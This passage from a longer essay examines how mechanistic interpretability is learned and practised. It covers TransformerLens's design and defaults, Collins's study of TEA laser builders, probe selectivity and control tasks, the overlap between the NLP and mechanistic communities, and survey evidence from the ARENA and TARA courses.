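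Nanda gave TransformerLens the same priority. On the library's introductory page, *Transformer Lens*, he writes that it is meant to keep the gap between an idea for an experiment and its result "as small as possible", so that research can feel like play. One command runs the model and saves every activation, so users can explore first and decide later what was interesting. Garcon saves only the activations a user requests, because saving them all from a very large model would produce an enormous amount of data. TransformerLens was therefore more convenient, at least on models small enough for its approach.

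Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, explains why short feedback loops can make research better as well as faster. Researchers usually begin a project confused, and they can't choose the next experiment until they have seen the result of the last one. If a project needs twenty experiments in sequence, they take a little over three hours at ten minutes each, or four weeks at one working day each. Extra staff or computers don't help much, because the experiments can't run in parallel.

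Speed also changes which experiments people run. A vague suspicion can justify a five-minute check, but probably not a week-long one. On GPT-2 small, a researcher can quickly repeat an ablation with a different average, which is how the IOI team corrected its early mistake. Nanda advises people to look for the quickest experiment that could show a project is hopeless before they spend months on it.

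Short feedback loops also make it easier for researchers to fool themselves. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If a useless measure has a 5% chance of looking striking on any one head, a researcher who plots all of them should expect about seven to look striking. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), Nanda suggests that beginners aim for a new plot every few minutes, and at that rate they will see many coincidences.

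Nanda is aware of the danger. He guesses that at least half of all papers are "basically useless" because their authors weren't sceptical enough, although he isn't referring only to work done in notebooks. He recommends working quickly and loosely only while exploring. Once researchers have a definite hypothesis, he wants them to measure more, choose their examples at random, and test the boring explanations. This is good advice, but TransformerLens makes only the exploring easier, so its users have to take the later steps on their own initiative.

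Short feedback loops may also influence which questions researchers choose, since small models give faster answers. Nanda writes that people can solve many important open problems with a small model in a Colab notebook. That may be true, but the answers may not hold for large models. Later tools are meant to reduce the temptation to study only small ones. *NNsight and NDIF* presents a shared service that runs researchers' experiments on models too big for their own computers. Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* offers outsiders code, a demo notebook and an interactive website, although the two models it mentions have only about one and two billion parameters.

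### What laser builders couldn't learn from papers

The last argument predates this software. In the summer of 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins visited seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had operated one since 1968 but kept it secret for two years. A journal then rejected the laboratory's first article on the laser as not particularly interesting, and most British scientists heard about it from a short note in *New Scientist*.

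Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. They succeeded after visiting and phoning a laboratory that already had one. In four of the twelve main transfers of know-how, someone worked at the source laboratory for a time.

Part of the reason was rivalry. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article contains "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let others do it. Another reason was that the builders didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, which people at the time considered insignificant. For another design, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise.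 One laboratory found these electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of these laboratories' lasers worked. Collins estimates that the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

He also claims that all knowledge depends partly on tacit rules, which people follow without being able to state them fully. For example, someone learning algebra already knows that an x in chalk means the same as an x in ink, though no teacher explains this.

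Runnable code can help with both rivalry and ignorance. An author can't easily leave out a step that the program needs, and the code records every setting, including those whose importance nobody has noticed. Buckheit and Donoho took this approach in signal processing long before TransformerLens. As part of the work described in *WaveLab and Reproducible Research* (1995), they released the code for all the figures in their published articles on wavelets, so that readers could see exactly which algorithms and settings they had used and change them.

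The patching example in TransformerLens's main demonstration notebook shows how small such details can be. The code overwrites the residual stream at the start of each layer, so an effect that appears at layers 8 and 9 comes from heads in layers 7 and 8. A paper could easily omit this, and its readers would then study the wrong heads. Before patching, the notebook also prints a logit difference of 4.276 for the clean sentence and −2.738 for the corrupted one. Anyone who copies the code can check their results against these values before going further. By contrast, one British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up.

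The comparison breaks down because success means different things in the two cases. A scientist who got a TEA laser to work had learned how to build one, but a student can run a notebook from top to bottom without learning how to design the next experiment. Running a notebook is more like buying a finished laser, as one British laboratory did after failing to build its own. Two of Collins's respondents tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device, and both failed. Mistakes are also harder to notice in code, because a badly designed patching experiment still produces a neat coloured grid, whereas a badly built laser produces no beam.

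More detail doesn't necessarily remove the need to ask someone. Collins describes a later article on the laser that included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, about as close as a printed article can get to runnable code. One American laboratory began by phoning the authors to check the measurements, and after the call it decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins says that science is more like learning a language or culture than transmitting "discrete bits of information". On that view, a notebook is very useful but doesn't teach everything a researcher needs to use a method.

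It is uncertain how far a study of lasers applies to software. Collins warns that the case is untypical and probably suits his argument unusually well, because the field was new and much of the skill was in handling physical objects. In a later study, Collins (2001) partly blames tacit knowledge for scientists' delay in repeating a measurement on sapphire, but that was also laboratory work. Software is easier to copy exactly, so its users should have less trouble repeating a result than the laser builders did, though they may have just as much trouble judging whether the result means anything.

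Nanda's teaching suggests he doesn't expect code to be enough. He has recorded himself doing research in real time so viewers can watch him decide what to try next, which a finished notebook leaves out. He also tells newcomers to make finding a mentor a major priority. He warns that novices often become confident in a research direction well before they learn to recognise a bad one.

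## The case for peer review and the older research literature

Researchers can recognise some bad directions by knowing what has already been tried. Before the mechanistic interpretability community formed, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had published peer-reviewed papers on the internals of language models and learned, through some embarrassing results, which methods were misleading. Critics of informal publishing argue that people who learned interpretability from forums and notebooks after 2021 often missed this work, and so repeated its discoveries and mistakes.

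### Two communities with one subject

Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers into the two communities by the lead authors' background. They count an author as mechanistic if the author entered the field through that community or the AI alignment community, and as part of the older group if the author has close ties to interpretability researchers at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Sorting by method would not have separated the groups, since both assigned jobs to attention heads, looked for concepts in single neurons and trained small classifiers on activations. Even sparse autoencoders resembled methods in NLP papers from 2018. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote in 2024 that the difference seemed to be mainly one of "the authors' social network".

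When mechanistic researchers began submitting to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, welcomed a 2023 paper on reading and controlling a model's internal representations, but said it ignored about five years of work on the same topics. Saphra and Wiegreffe say the neglected work included direct precedents and better baselines. Andreas said it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Tim Davidson found it exciting but concerning to watch the mechanistic community rediscover manifolds, a well-studied kind of curved geometry.

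This evidence is a handful of posts, some of them jokes, and nobody seems to have counted how often mechanistic papers miss a precedent. Saphra isn't a neutral historian, since she had published in the older literature, though she and Wiegreffe thank Olah and Nanda for feedback. The two groups also had some contact, since Belinkov co-authored the ROME paper, from which many mechanistic researchers learned about activation patching.

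### Where the reading lists begin

Saphra and Wiegreffe say in a footnote that popular tutorials and guides often begin their review of language-model research in 2021 or 2022. That is roughly when Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread began. Readers who start there miss NLP researchers' earlier debates about whether attention patterns explain anything, whether single neurons are a sensible unit of study, and what a successful classifier proves.

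In his 2024 reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, Nanda says he is deliberately ignoring academic norms such as citing the first paper on a technique, and that he is "massively biased towards recent work". The list begins with an Anthropic article from 2021. In the section on activation patching, he gives five names for the technique and complains that people can't agree on one, but he omits both of the 2020 papers that introduced it.

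The list is for people with little time, and many of the older papers are about types of network that few people still use. A newcomer who skips them usually misses only some history, and the original authors lose some credit. But some, most clearly those on probing, explain how a method can give the wrong answer, and a newcomer who misses one of these may publish something false.

### What probing researchers had learned by 2019

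A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations without changing the network. For example, the probe might receive the activation for each word and predict whether the word is a noun or a verb. Accurate predictions may not be enough to show that the network represents grammar.

In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers tested probes on random representations, which can't contain anything learned from text. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that, without proper experimental design, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from these than from trained networks. Probes can succeed on random representations because a network with random weights turns "cat" into a vector that is meaningless but may still be distinctive enough to identify the word. Given enough examples, a probe can learn that this vector goes with "noun", so the grammar is in the probe, which has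 in effect memorised a dictionary.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can do this. They kept the text and the set of possible labels, but gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "The" might become a verb, "cat" a determiner and "sleeps" a noun, in both the training text and the test text. No language model could have learned these labels from ordinary writing. A probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its label. The researchers then subtracted one score from the other:

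*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task*

Suppose two probes each label 200 test words, with these invented results. Probe A gets 194 real labels and 186 random ones right, so its selectivity is 97% − 93% = 4 percentage points. Probe B gets 192 and 130 right, so its selectivity is 96% − 65% = 31 points. Probe A is slightly more accurate, but it memorises so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. Probe B's result is more informative, because it probably could not have reached 96% by memorising alone.

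Hewitt and Liang's real results were much like this. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for 45 parts of speech:

| Probe and layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

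The large probe was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one but less than half as selective. Even the linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, predicted 71% of the meaningless labels correctly. Dropout, the usual remedy, randomly switches off parts of a probe during training. It did not reliably make the neural-network probes more selective, and shrinking them worked better.

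The comparison between layers matters most for interpretability, because researchers often use probes to find where a network represents something. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at predicting parts of speech than probes on the second, but those on the second were clearly more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may be due only to the probe identifying individual words more easily there.

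NLP researchers went on to question control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that puts the probing question to the language model as a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison. But the paper's tests on random models had suggested the opposite. The researchers concluded that the score on a control task also depends on the network's representations, which can make random labels easier or harder to learn. A control task also can't show whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

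This history supports the older literature more than it supports peer review. Reviewers had accepted probing papers for years before anyone introduced these checks, and Hewitt and Liang's list of papers that relied on dropout includes several by Belinkov. In Hewitt and Liang's own preprint, the text gives the simplest probe's default selectivity on a second task as 16.7, but the table gives 6.6. The older community did better because its members read and corrected each other's papers. By 2019 a newcomer could find the problem and a partial solution, and soon afterwards the objections to that solution.

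### Whether tutorials teach the control task

Some university courses teach the older research well, presenting it and mechanistic research as parts of one subject. In *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, a lecture at Boston University, Mueller (2026) defines control tasks and selectivity as Hewitt and Liang did and then covers the IOI circuit. Slides from a University of Maryland course include control tasks and the arguments for simple and complex probes.

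The Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on probes also has a section on control tasks, but the test is different. Students train a probe for one concept, such as past tense, and check that it does no better than chance at predicting another, such as negation. This can reveal that the probe has picked up something the two concepts share. But a probe that had memorised the tense of every word would still pass if tense and negation were unrelated in the examples.

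In a separate check, students randomise the training labels and see whether the probe still reaches high accuracy. This is closer to the original idea, but it leaves out the fixed label that Hewitt and Liang gave each word so that a memorising probe would also succeed on new text. If every example gets its own random label, even the most powerful probe should score no better than chance on new examples, so only its score on the training data can show how much it memorises. The tutorial does say that a good probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, and it tells students to follow up with activation patching.

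ARENA added a chapter on linear probes in early 2026. According to *New ARENA material*, the post announcing it, students replicate work on how models represent true and false statements and on detecting deception. Neither the post nor *ARENA chapter 1.3.1 · Linear Probes*, an outside companion to the chapter, mentions control tasks. The companion does stress checking whether the probe still works on a new dataset and whether pushing activations along its direction changes the model's answer. Another outside guide, arena-in-12-weeks' *Linear probes*, adds a test with shuffled labels and a baseline that predicts the answer from the text alone.

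ARENA students therefore probably don't learn about control tasks by name. This matters less than it would have in 2019, because the chapter mostly uses linear probes, which were the more selective kind in Hewitt and Liang's main experiment, and because a probe can't look up the truth of a whole sentence word by word. Students who later train a larger probe to label individual words would need to know about control tasks.

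People on the forums know the general lesson, though not always where it came from. *Linear vs non-linear probes for interpretability*, a 2026 post, calls the subject "old news and well-known" but says it was hard to point to a single post that explained it. The post argues that a positive result from a more powerful probe is weaker evidence about the model. It suggests training a probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model as a control, and warns that this probe might succeed too. It doesn't cite Hewitt and Liang, who made much the same argument nearly seven years earlier and gave a numerical measure of the problem.

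Researchers still use that number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will help it answer correctly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting where a state came from. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes at the main layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A review from the same month, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also explains selectivity, but it describes the control labels only as random and omits that each word always keeps the same label. Reviews, like tutorials,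 can leave out details of the method.

### Examples that worked

Another argument against the informal channel is that it favours clean, successful results. Forum readers find it easier to upvote a clear story with a striking picture than pages of ambiguous comparisons, and tutorial writers need an example that works. If researchers find clean circuits for three of the 20 behaviours they study, and all three become tutorials, students will see the method succeed every time, even though its success rate was 15%.

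According to *How ARENA Course Material Gets Made*, ARENA's writers start with something concrete, replicate it and then turn it into exercises. Replication filters out results that don't hold up, which protects students, but it also means that they seldom see an analysis that went nowhere, which is a common outcome in research.

A striking example can also make people forget to ask about baselines. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of its Claude model with one sparse-autoencoder feature turned up, which made it talk obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge. Nanda says in his reading list that many people concluded they needed a sparse autoencoder to steer a model. In his view, the accompanying paper didn't show that steering with one worked better than simpler methods, or even than a prompt. The demonstration showed that the features had real effects, as Anthropic intended, but nobody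 had tested the claim that readers took from it.

In a series of Alignment Forum posts in early 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, argued that safety-minded interpretability researchers were isolated, renamed existing ideas, worked on toy problems and chose favourable examples. In a survey of the field from the same period, Räuker, Casper and colleagues called for benchmarks and for methods that help engineers diagnose and fix models. Researchers have since questioned the field's tractability, the soundness of its methods and the significance of its results. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) cite these critiques in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, but they think philosophers can help and do not consider the field hopeless.

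Some of this criticism also applies to conferences. Nanda suspects that the IOI paper was "optimised for getting into ICLR", and he doubts that it is worth reading very closely, though he values the circuit itself. His list also recommends *Fact Finding*, a series of posts in which his own team at Google DeepMind reports that it failed to work out how a model stores facts. A failure like that is probably easier to post than to get past reviewers. Tutorials can include failures too, and one of ARENA's new exercises asks students to find out why a steering experiment didn't work. Selection is a good reason to distrust the success rate that a set of tutorials suggests, but there is little evidence that selection is worse on forums than at conferences.

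### What the newcomers brought

The older community also had trouble reaching readers. BlackboxNLP was popular with NLP researchers from its first year, but their work got little attention in the wider field of machine learning. When Saphra analysed the papers at ICML 2020, she found that over three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. A newcomer from machine learning could easily have missed the probing literature even if they had never read a forum.

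The mechanistic community then brought people and money. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit it with much of the recent growth in interpretability, and note that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, have given millions in grants. NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic, partly because students and funders were looking for that word. The added people and funding are good reasons to welcome the newcomers, though they could have read the older papers without losing their enthusiasm.

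A stronger reply is that newcomers sometimes corrected earlier work. Researchers had trained a language model on moves from the board game Othello and used probes to look for the board state inside it. Non-linear probes could find whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear ones couldn't. Nanda then found that linear probes worked when trained to tell whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. The first team had needed a more powerful probe because it had used the wrong categories. With a control task, the team might have learned that the probe was computing part of the answer itself, but it wouldn't have learned which categories to use.

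### How far the communities have merged

In 2023 Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit to NLP venues, and BlackboxNLP held a panel with them about the divide between the two communities. Two years later BlackboxNLP ran a shared task (a competition on a common problem) based on a mechanistic interpretability benchmark. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) cites one of the entries. The mechanistic community still holds its own workshop at ICML.

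People from the two sides also write together. Belinkov co-wrote a 2025 conference paper, cited in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), on circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features. Casper and Nanda co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic and other organisations, and it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says that the earlier clash led to a productive exchange and that people now often class probing as a mechanistic method.

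Nanda's priorities have moved closer to those of his critics. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explains that his team has turned from ambitious reverse engineering to work it can test on concrete tasks.

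By late 2026 the two groups share methods, some venues and many authors, but reading habits have changed less. A student at Boston University learns about selectivity in the same lecture as the IOI circuit, while someone who relies on forum posts may learn that powerful probes are untrustworthy without learning that selectivity is a standard way to measure the problem.

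## How far tutorials and courses have widened access

Defenders of the informal channel say it brings in people who would otherwise never have entered the field. The most detailed published evidence comes from ARENA, which offers its exercises free online and teaches them in person in London. Its organisers survey each group of participants before and after the course, so part of the claim can be checked against numbers.

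### ARENA 8.0 and the three rounds before it

ARENA's eighth round ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. It received 571 applications and selected participants through a coding test and interviews. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished. An optional first week covered the basics of neural networks. The next three weeks covered interpretability (including the IOI exercise), reinforcement learning and language model evaluation, and participants spent the last week on their own projects.

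On a ten-point scale, participants' average rating of their own skill in mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to 6.4. Their confidence that they could identify a circuit rose more, from 4.3 to 7.9. It seems reasonable that they finished more confident about this task, which they had practised, than about the subject as a whole.

The participants also estimated that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to reach the same level alone. This figure is the sum of separate estimates for the four taught weeks of the five-week course and leaves out the projects. By their own estimates, they learned about 2.4 times as fast over those four weeks as they would have alone.

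| Round | Applications | Participants | With or pursuing a doctorate | Interpretability skill, before and after | Weeks to learn it all alone | Of which interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0, April–May 2025 | about 350 | 28 | 11 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 9.3 | 3.1 |
| ARENA 6.0, September 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 7 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 10.8 | 3.5 |
| ARENA 7.0, January–February 2026 | about 370 | 29 | 7 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 9.4 | 3.2 |
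| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 12 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 9.6 | 2.4 |

Applications doubled between September 2025 and the summer of 2026, while the number of places hardly changed, so the share of applicants who joined the course fell from almost 10% to under 5%. The ratings show no such trend, as participants in the seventh round reported an unusually large gain and the other three groups reported gains of between 2.4 and 2.7 points.

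The estimated time needed to learn interpretability on one's own fell in the latest survey round. Some participants said that they and others had got through only about half of that week's material, which would take less time to learn alone. Better AI tutors may also have made studying alone faster, but the surveys can't separate these explanations.

### Why the ratings are hard to interpret

There is no comparison group, and people who can pass a coding test and set aside five weeks to study would probably have learned something in that time anyway. In the comments on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a forum post about the course, one of the course's organisers mentions an unpublished look at applicants near the cut-off. Attending seemed to help them, but he concedes that the effect could come from having ARENA on a CV. About two dozen people won places in these four rounds but didn't attend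 the round they were accepted for. Following them up would take little effort, though they would make a small and imperfect comparison group.

The ratings also depend on how well people know their own ability. If "error" is the amount by which someone overrates themselves, then

*rated gain = real gain + (error after − error before)*

Suppose a beginner's skill rises from 2 to 5 during a course. She rates herself 4 at the start, because she hasn't heard of most of the methods she can't use, and correctly rates herself 5 at the end. Her ratings show a gain of 1, although she gained 3. A modest physicist might rate himself 2 at the start when he deserves a 4, then correctly rate himself 5 at the end, so his ratings would show a gain of 3 when he had gained 1.

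Participants seem both to overrate and to underrate themselves at the start. Some in ARENA 6.0 said they had only later realised how much they hadn't known, so their ratings understated their progress. The organisers then began asking participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. In ARENA 7.0, similar numbers said their ratings had been too high, too low and about right. In ARENA 8.0, most said they had been about right, but a sizeable minority said too low and only two said too high, so the latest gain may be somewhat inflated.

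Jobs would be stronger evidence of wider access, but the eighth round's results are also inconclusive. Six people finished it with full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had secured those jobs before the course began. The course did help two others, who were in hiring processes that came directly from attending.

The surveys measure confidence, which is their biggest gap as evidence about the reliability of research. A participant can be certain that she can find a circuit and still believe a bad one. A better test would give people a short write-up with a planted mistake, such as a patching result read from the wrong layer, and count how many find it before and after the course. ARENA's reports don't describe any such test.

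### Which outsiders the course admits

Twelve of the 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0 held or were pursuing doctorates, and eight came from AI safety work or fellowships. ARENA advertises mainly where people already interested in AI safety will see it, and describes itself as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme". Its participants are quite different from the students with just a web browser whom defenders of informal channels tend to have in mind.

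Many of the academics were nonetheless newcomers to AI safety who wanted to move into it from fields such as epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. ARENA gave them a way into a new subject, but they already knew how to do research. Earlier groups were more mixed. Participants in ARENA 6.0 ranged from an 18-year-old student to a 53-year-old with experience in software and consulting, and included people from Kenya, the Philippines and Argentina. There is fairly good evidence that ARENA helps people change fields, but weaker evidence that it admits people without much formal education. The number of participants with doctorates varies too much between rounds to show a trend.

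### People who use the free material

The 110 participants in these four rounds are probably a small fraction of ARENA's students. ARENA published its exercises because it had far more applicants than places, and it runs a Slack group where people can find study partners. It doesn't seem to have published how many people visit the material or finish it. In early 2026 ARENA moved the material to a new website and said it intended to add user accounts and progress trackers, which could eventually provide those numbers.

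For now, the evidence consists of individual learners' accounts. *ARENA learning experience*, a log of private study, records 42.7 hours spent on the material, or about seven days at the London course's roughly six working hours a day. The learner used Colab for lack of a suitable graphics card and skipped an early exercise as more advanced than necessary. Another learner's notes, titled *ARENA*, describe a study group that worked through the curriculum, and trace the curriculum back to an earlier bootcamp by Redwood Research. People who publish such notes are probably more persistent than most, and these accounts leave out those who gave up early.

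The best estimate of how many people would give up studying alone comes from TARA, a part-time course that taught much of ARENA's material in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025. TARA admitted 21 of 46 applicants and met on Saturdays for 14 weeks, and 19 participants finished. Those 19 put their chances of completing the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, and nine of them put theirs at 30% or lower. If these estimates were right, about eight of the 19 would have completed it alone.

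People who have just finished a course they liked may exaggerate how much they needed it, and TARA left out reinforcement learning, so its participants hadn't completed the full curriculum even with help. TARA also held a deposit of 150 Australian dollars from each participant, which gave them another reason to keep going. But an ARENA 8.0 participant made a similar point without any numbers, saying that the main benefit of the course was less its speed than that "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

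Free material has probably widened access most by letting other people run courses. TARA, which had volunteer organisers, free rooms and an existing curriculum, cost about 900 Australian dollars per participant. *Yanni Kyriacos's quick takes* reports that TARA's first round of 2026 accepted about 75 people in six cities, nearly three times as many as finished ARENA 8.0. The second round was open to applicants in twelve cities, from Auckland to Delhi. Two other courses use the same curriculum. One is an eight-week fellowship advertised online, for which *Help support the next generation of AI safety talent* seeks teaching assistants, and the other is ARBOx, a two-week course in Oxford. Even so, many more applicants meet ARBOx's technical requirements than the course can take, according to OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026).

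It is harder to establish what these students go on to do. *Zac Broeren's quick takes* reports that, of 15 TARA graduates from 2025 whom the organisers tracked, nine had a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year. Nineteen people finished that round, so the share for the whole group is between 47% and 68%, depending on what happened to the four who weren't tracked. As with ARENA, nobody knows how many would have found such positions without the course. One TARA participant was turning a project on linear probes into a paper, but there seems to be no list of papers by people who learned the field from free material.

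### Content or judgement

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* was written by a research manager at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, who has been both a student and a teaching assistant on ARENA. The post argues that the course teaches the wrong skills. Its exercises are small and self-contained, and each has one right answer that a unit test (a short program that checks the student's code) can confirm, whereas researchers have to decide which experiment to run and whether to believe the result. The post proposes making the existing notebooks an entry requirement and spending four weeks on week-long research projects.

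A unit test can check that a student's patching function copies the right activation into the right place, but not whether the student then overlooks a circuit's backup heads, as Nanda did at first.

The post also claims that ARENA works mainly as a signal. Many participants have already done safety research before they arrive, and at least four people went on to competitive fellowships after only the two weeks of ARBOx. The author suspects they would have got in anyway. The ARENA organiser replied that the ARBOx cases could equally show that a structured curriculum makes people better applicants. An ARBOx organiser added that participants rated the course an average of 9.15 out of 10 for developing their technical skills, much higher than they rated its value as a signal. These ratings are again self-reported, and participants may be reluctant to say they came for the certificate. The placement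 record is consistent with both explanations.

A former participant who posts as "sturb" gave the critics their most direct evidence. Sturb enjoyed the course and rated its materials highly, but found that solving the exercises hadn't led to noticeably better research. For sturb, the lasting benefits were confidence, friendships and time spent with researchers. Sturb also thought that coding agents had made much of the notebooks' detail less important. The point has some merit, and participants in ARENA 8.0 often asked to be taught how to work with such agents. But someone who has never written a patching function is less likely to notice when an agent patches the wrong layer.

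The strongest objection to the proposal is that it might leave too few people to apply. The ARENA organiser expected research projects to teach more than exercises if everyone arrived already knowing the material, but he doubted that enough people would, since "people generally struggle to work through ARENA materials themselves". This is a reasonable defence of the course, but it counts against the claim that the materials widen access, because everyone outside the course has to rely on them.

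The two sides disagree less than the post's title suggests. Several commenters wanted the projects as a next step after ARENA, and the author accepts that taking the course is better than not taking it. ARENA 8.0 added a hackathon to its project week, but some participants still wanted longer projects. In the week on evaluating models, some also asked for more guidance on baselines and statistical significance, having noticed that being able to run a test didn't mean they knew what it proved.

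### Explanations, code, computing power and mentors

Explanations are now easy to get. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety*, a free online course of about 30 hours, teaches interpretability and other subjects through reading and group discussion. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people across all its courses since 2022, and it lists ARENA among the competitive programmes its students might try next. Code is almost as easy to get, since learners can open the same exercises that ARENA's participants use in London, with solutions.

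Tutorials rely on Colab for computing power, so they mostly give access to research on small models. A learner who wants to study large models needs a shared research service, a grant or an employer.

Online tutorials and course materials provide little mentoring. Participants in ARENA's London course can call on a teaching assistant through Slack, and many named the assistants as the best part of the course. They also said they learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner, from researchers who happened to be in the building. Harry Collins found a similar reliance on personal contact in his study of scientists building lasers, none of whom succeeded using written instructions alone.

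EleutherAI, an open research community, tried providing mentors directly in August 2025. Working without a budget, it matched newcomers with researchers on 12 projects in interpretability and other areas of AI. More than 500 people applied. The organisers accepted 142, and 99 were still active at the end. At least four workshop papers followed, the first publication for most of the participants involved. The papers' subjects include piano music, audio compression and steering a language model away from false statements, so they are better evidence about mentoring than about interpretability. Other people can still check a paper, unlike a rating out of ten.

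AI tutors may take over part of this work. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* predicts that teaching assistants will matter less as language models get better at explaining. The post also answers all the objections that Gemini and Claude raised when asked for them, though according to a note added later, human commenters came up with stronger ones.

Mentoring is also the hardest part of a course to offer for free. Another reader adds no cost to a notebook, but TARA put the cost of one more student at about 380 Australian dollars, as long as it did not have to hire a second teaching assistant.

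## How library defaults change measurements

People who learn interpretability from a free notebook often have no mentor to ask about its settings. Many of those settings don't appear in the notebook because they are defaults of the library it loads. A default can change what a researcher measures without changing the model's output, so nothing looks wrong. In one well-documented example, the older TransformerLens loader rewrote the weights of every model it loaded unless the user turned this off.

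TransformerLens' reference page, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, gives a formula for each change the loader makes by default, and *further comments*, a longer technical note on the library's code, derives the formulas. In exact arithmetic, none of these changes affects the model's predictions, but several affect intermediate values that researchers measure.

### Folding LayerNorm into the next layer

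Every part of GPT-2 that reads from the residual stream first applies LayerNorm. If x₀ is the stream's vector at one token, LayerNorm has four steps:

1. Subtract the mean of the entries: *x₁ = x₀ − mean(x₀)*
2. Divide by their typical size: *x₂ = x₁ / √mean(x₁²)*
3. Multiply each entry by a learned scale: *x₃ = x₂ · w*
4. Add a learned shift: *x₄ = x₃ + b*

The next layer multiplies the result by its weights W and adds its own bias B. Steps 3 and 4 are therefore a multiplication and an addition that come just before another multiplication and addition, and simple algebra merges them:

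*(x₂ · w + b) W + B = x₂ (w · W) + (bW + B)*

The loader folds LayerNorm's scale w and bias b into the next linear layer, storing w · W in place of that layer's weights W and bW + B in place of its bias B. LayerNorm then only subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

Folding doesn't change the next layer's output, as an example with a stream of two entries instead of 768 shows. If x₀ = (3, 1), the mean is 2, so x₁ = (1, −1). The typical size of those entries is 1, so x₂ is also (1, −1). Suppose the scale is (2, 0.5), the shift is (0.1, 0), the next layer's weights are (3, 4) and its bias is 1. With the original weights, LayerNorm produces (2.1, −0.5), and the next layer outputs 2.1 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 5.3. After folding, the weights are (6, 2) and the bias is 1.3. LayerNorm then produces (1, −1), and the next layer outputs 6 − 2 + 1.3 = 5.3.

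The loader also subtracts the mean from the folded weights, which turns (6, 2) into (2, −2). The output is still 2 + 2 + 1.3 = 5.3, because the entries of x₂ always add up to zero.

A researcher who records the vector between LayerNorm and the next layer will get (2.1, −0.5) from one version of the model and (1, −1) from the other. Both measurements are correct, and the two versions behave identically.

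### Centring what each part writes

LayerNorm's first step discards the mean of the vector it receives. Since every part of GPT-2 applies LayerNorm before reading from the stream, the mean of whatever a head or MLP writes there never has any effect. The loader removes it in advance from the token and position vectors and from the weights of every head and MLP that write to the stream:

*W_write → W_write − (mean of each row)*

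Centring a vector, which means subtracting its mean from each entry, can change how similar it looks to another. Suppose one head writes (4, 1, 1) and another writes (1, 4, 1). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, is 0.5. Both have a mean of 2, so centring turns them into (2, −1, −1) and (−1, 2, −1). Their cosine similarity is now −0.5, so heads that appeared to write similar things now appear to work against each other. In GPT-2 small, centring removes only one of 768 directions, so the change will usually be much smaller unless the vectors have large means.

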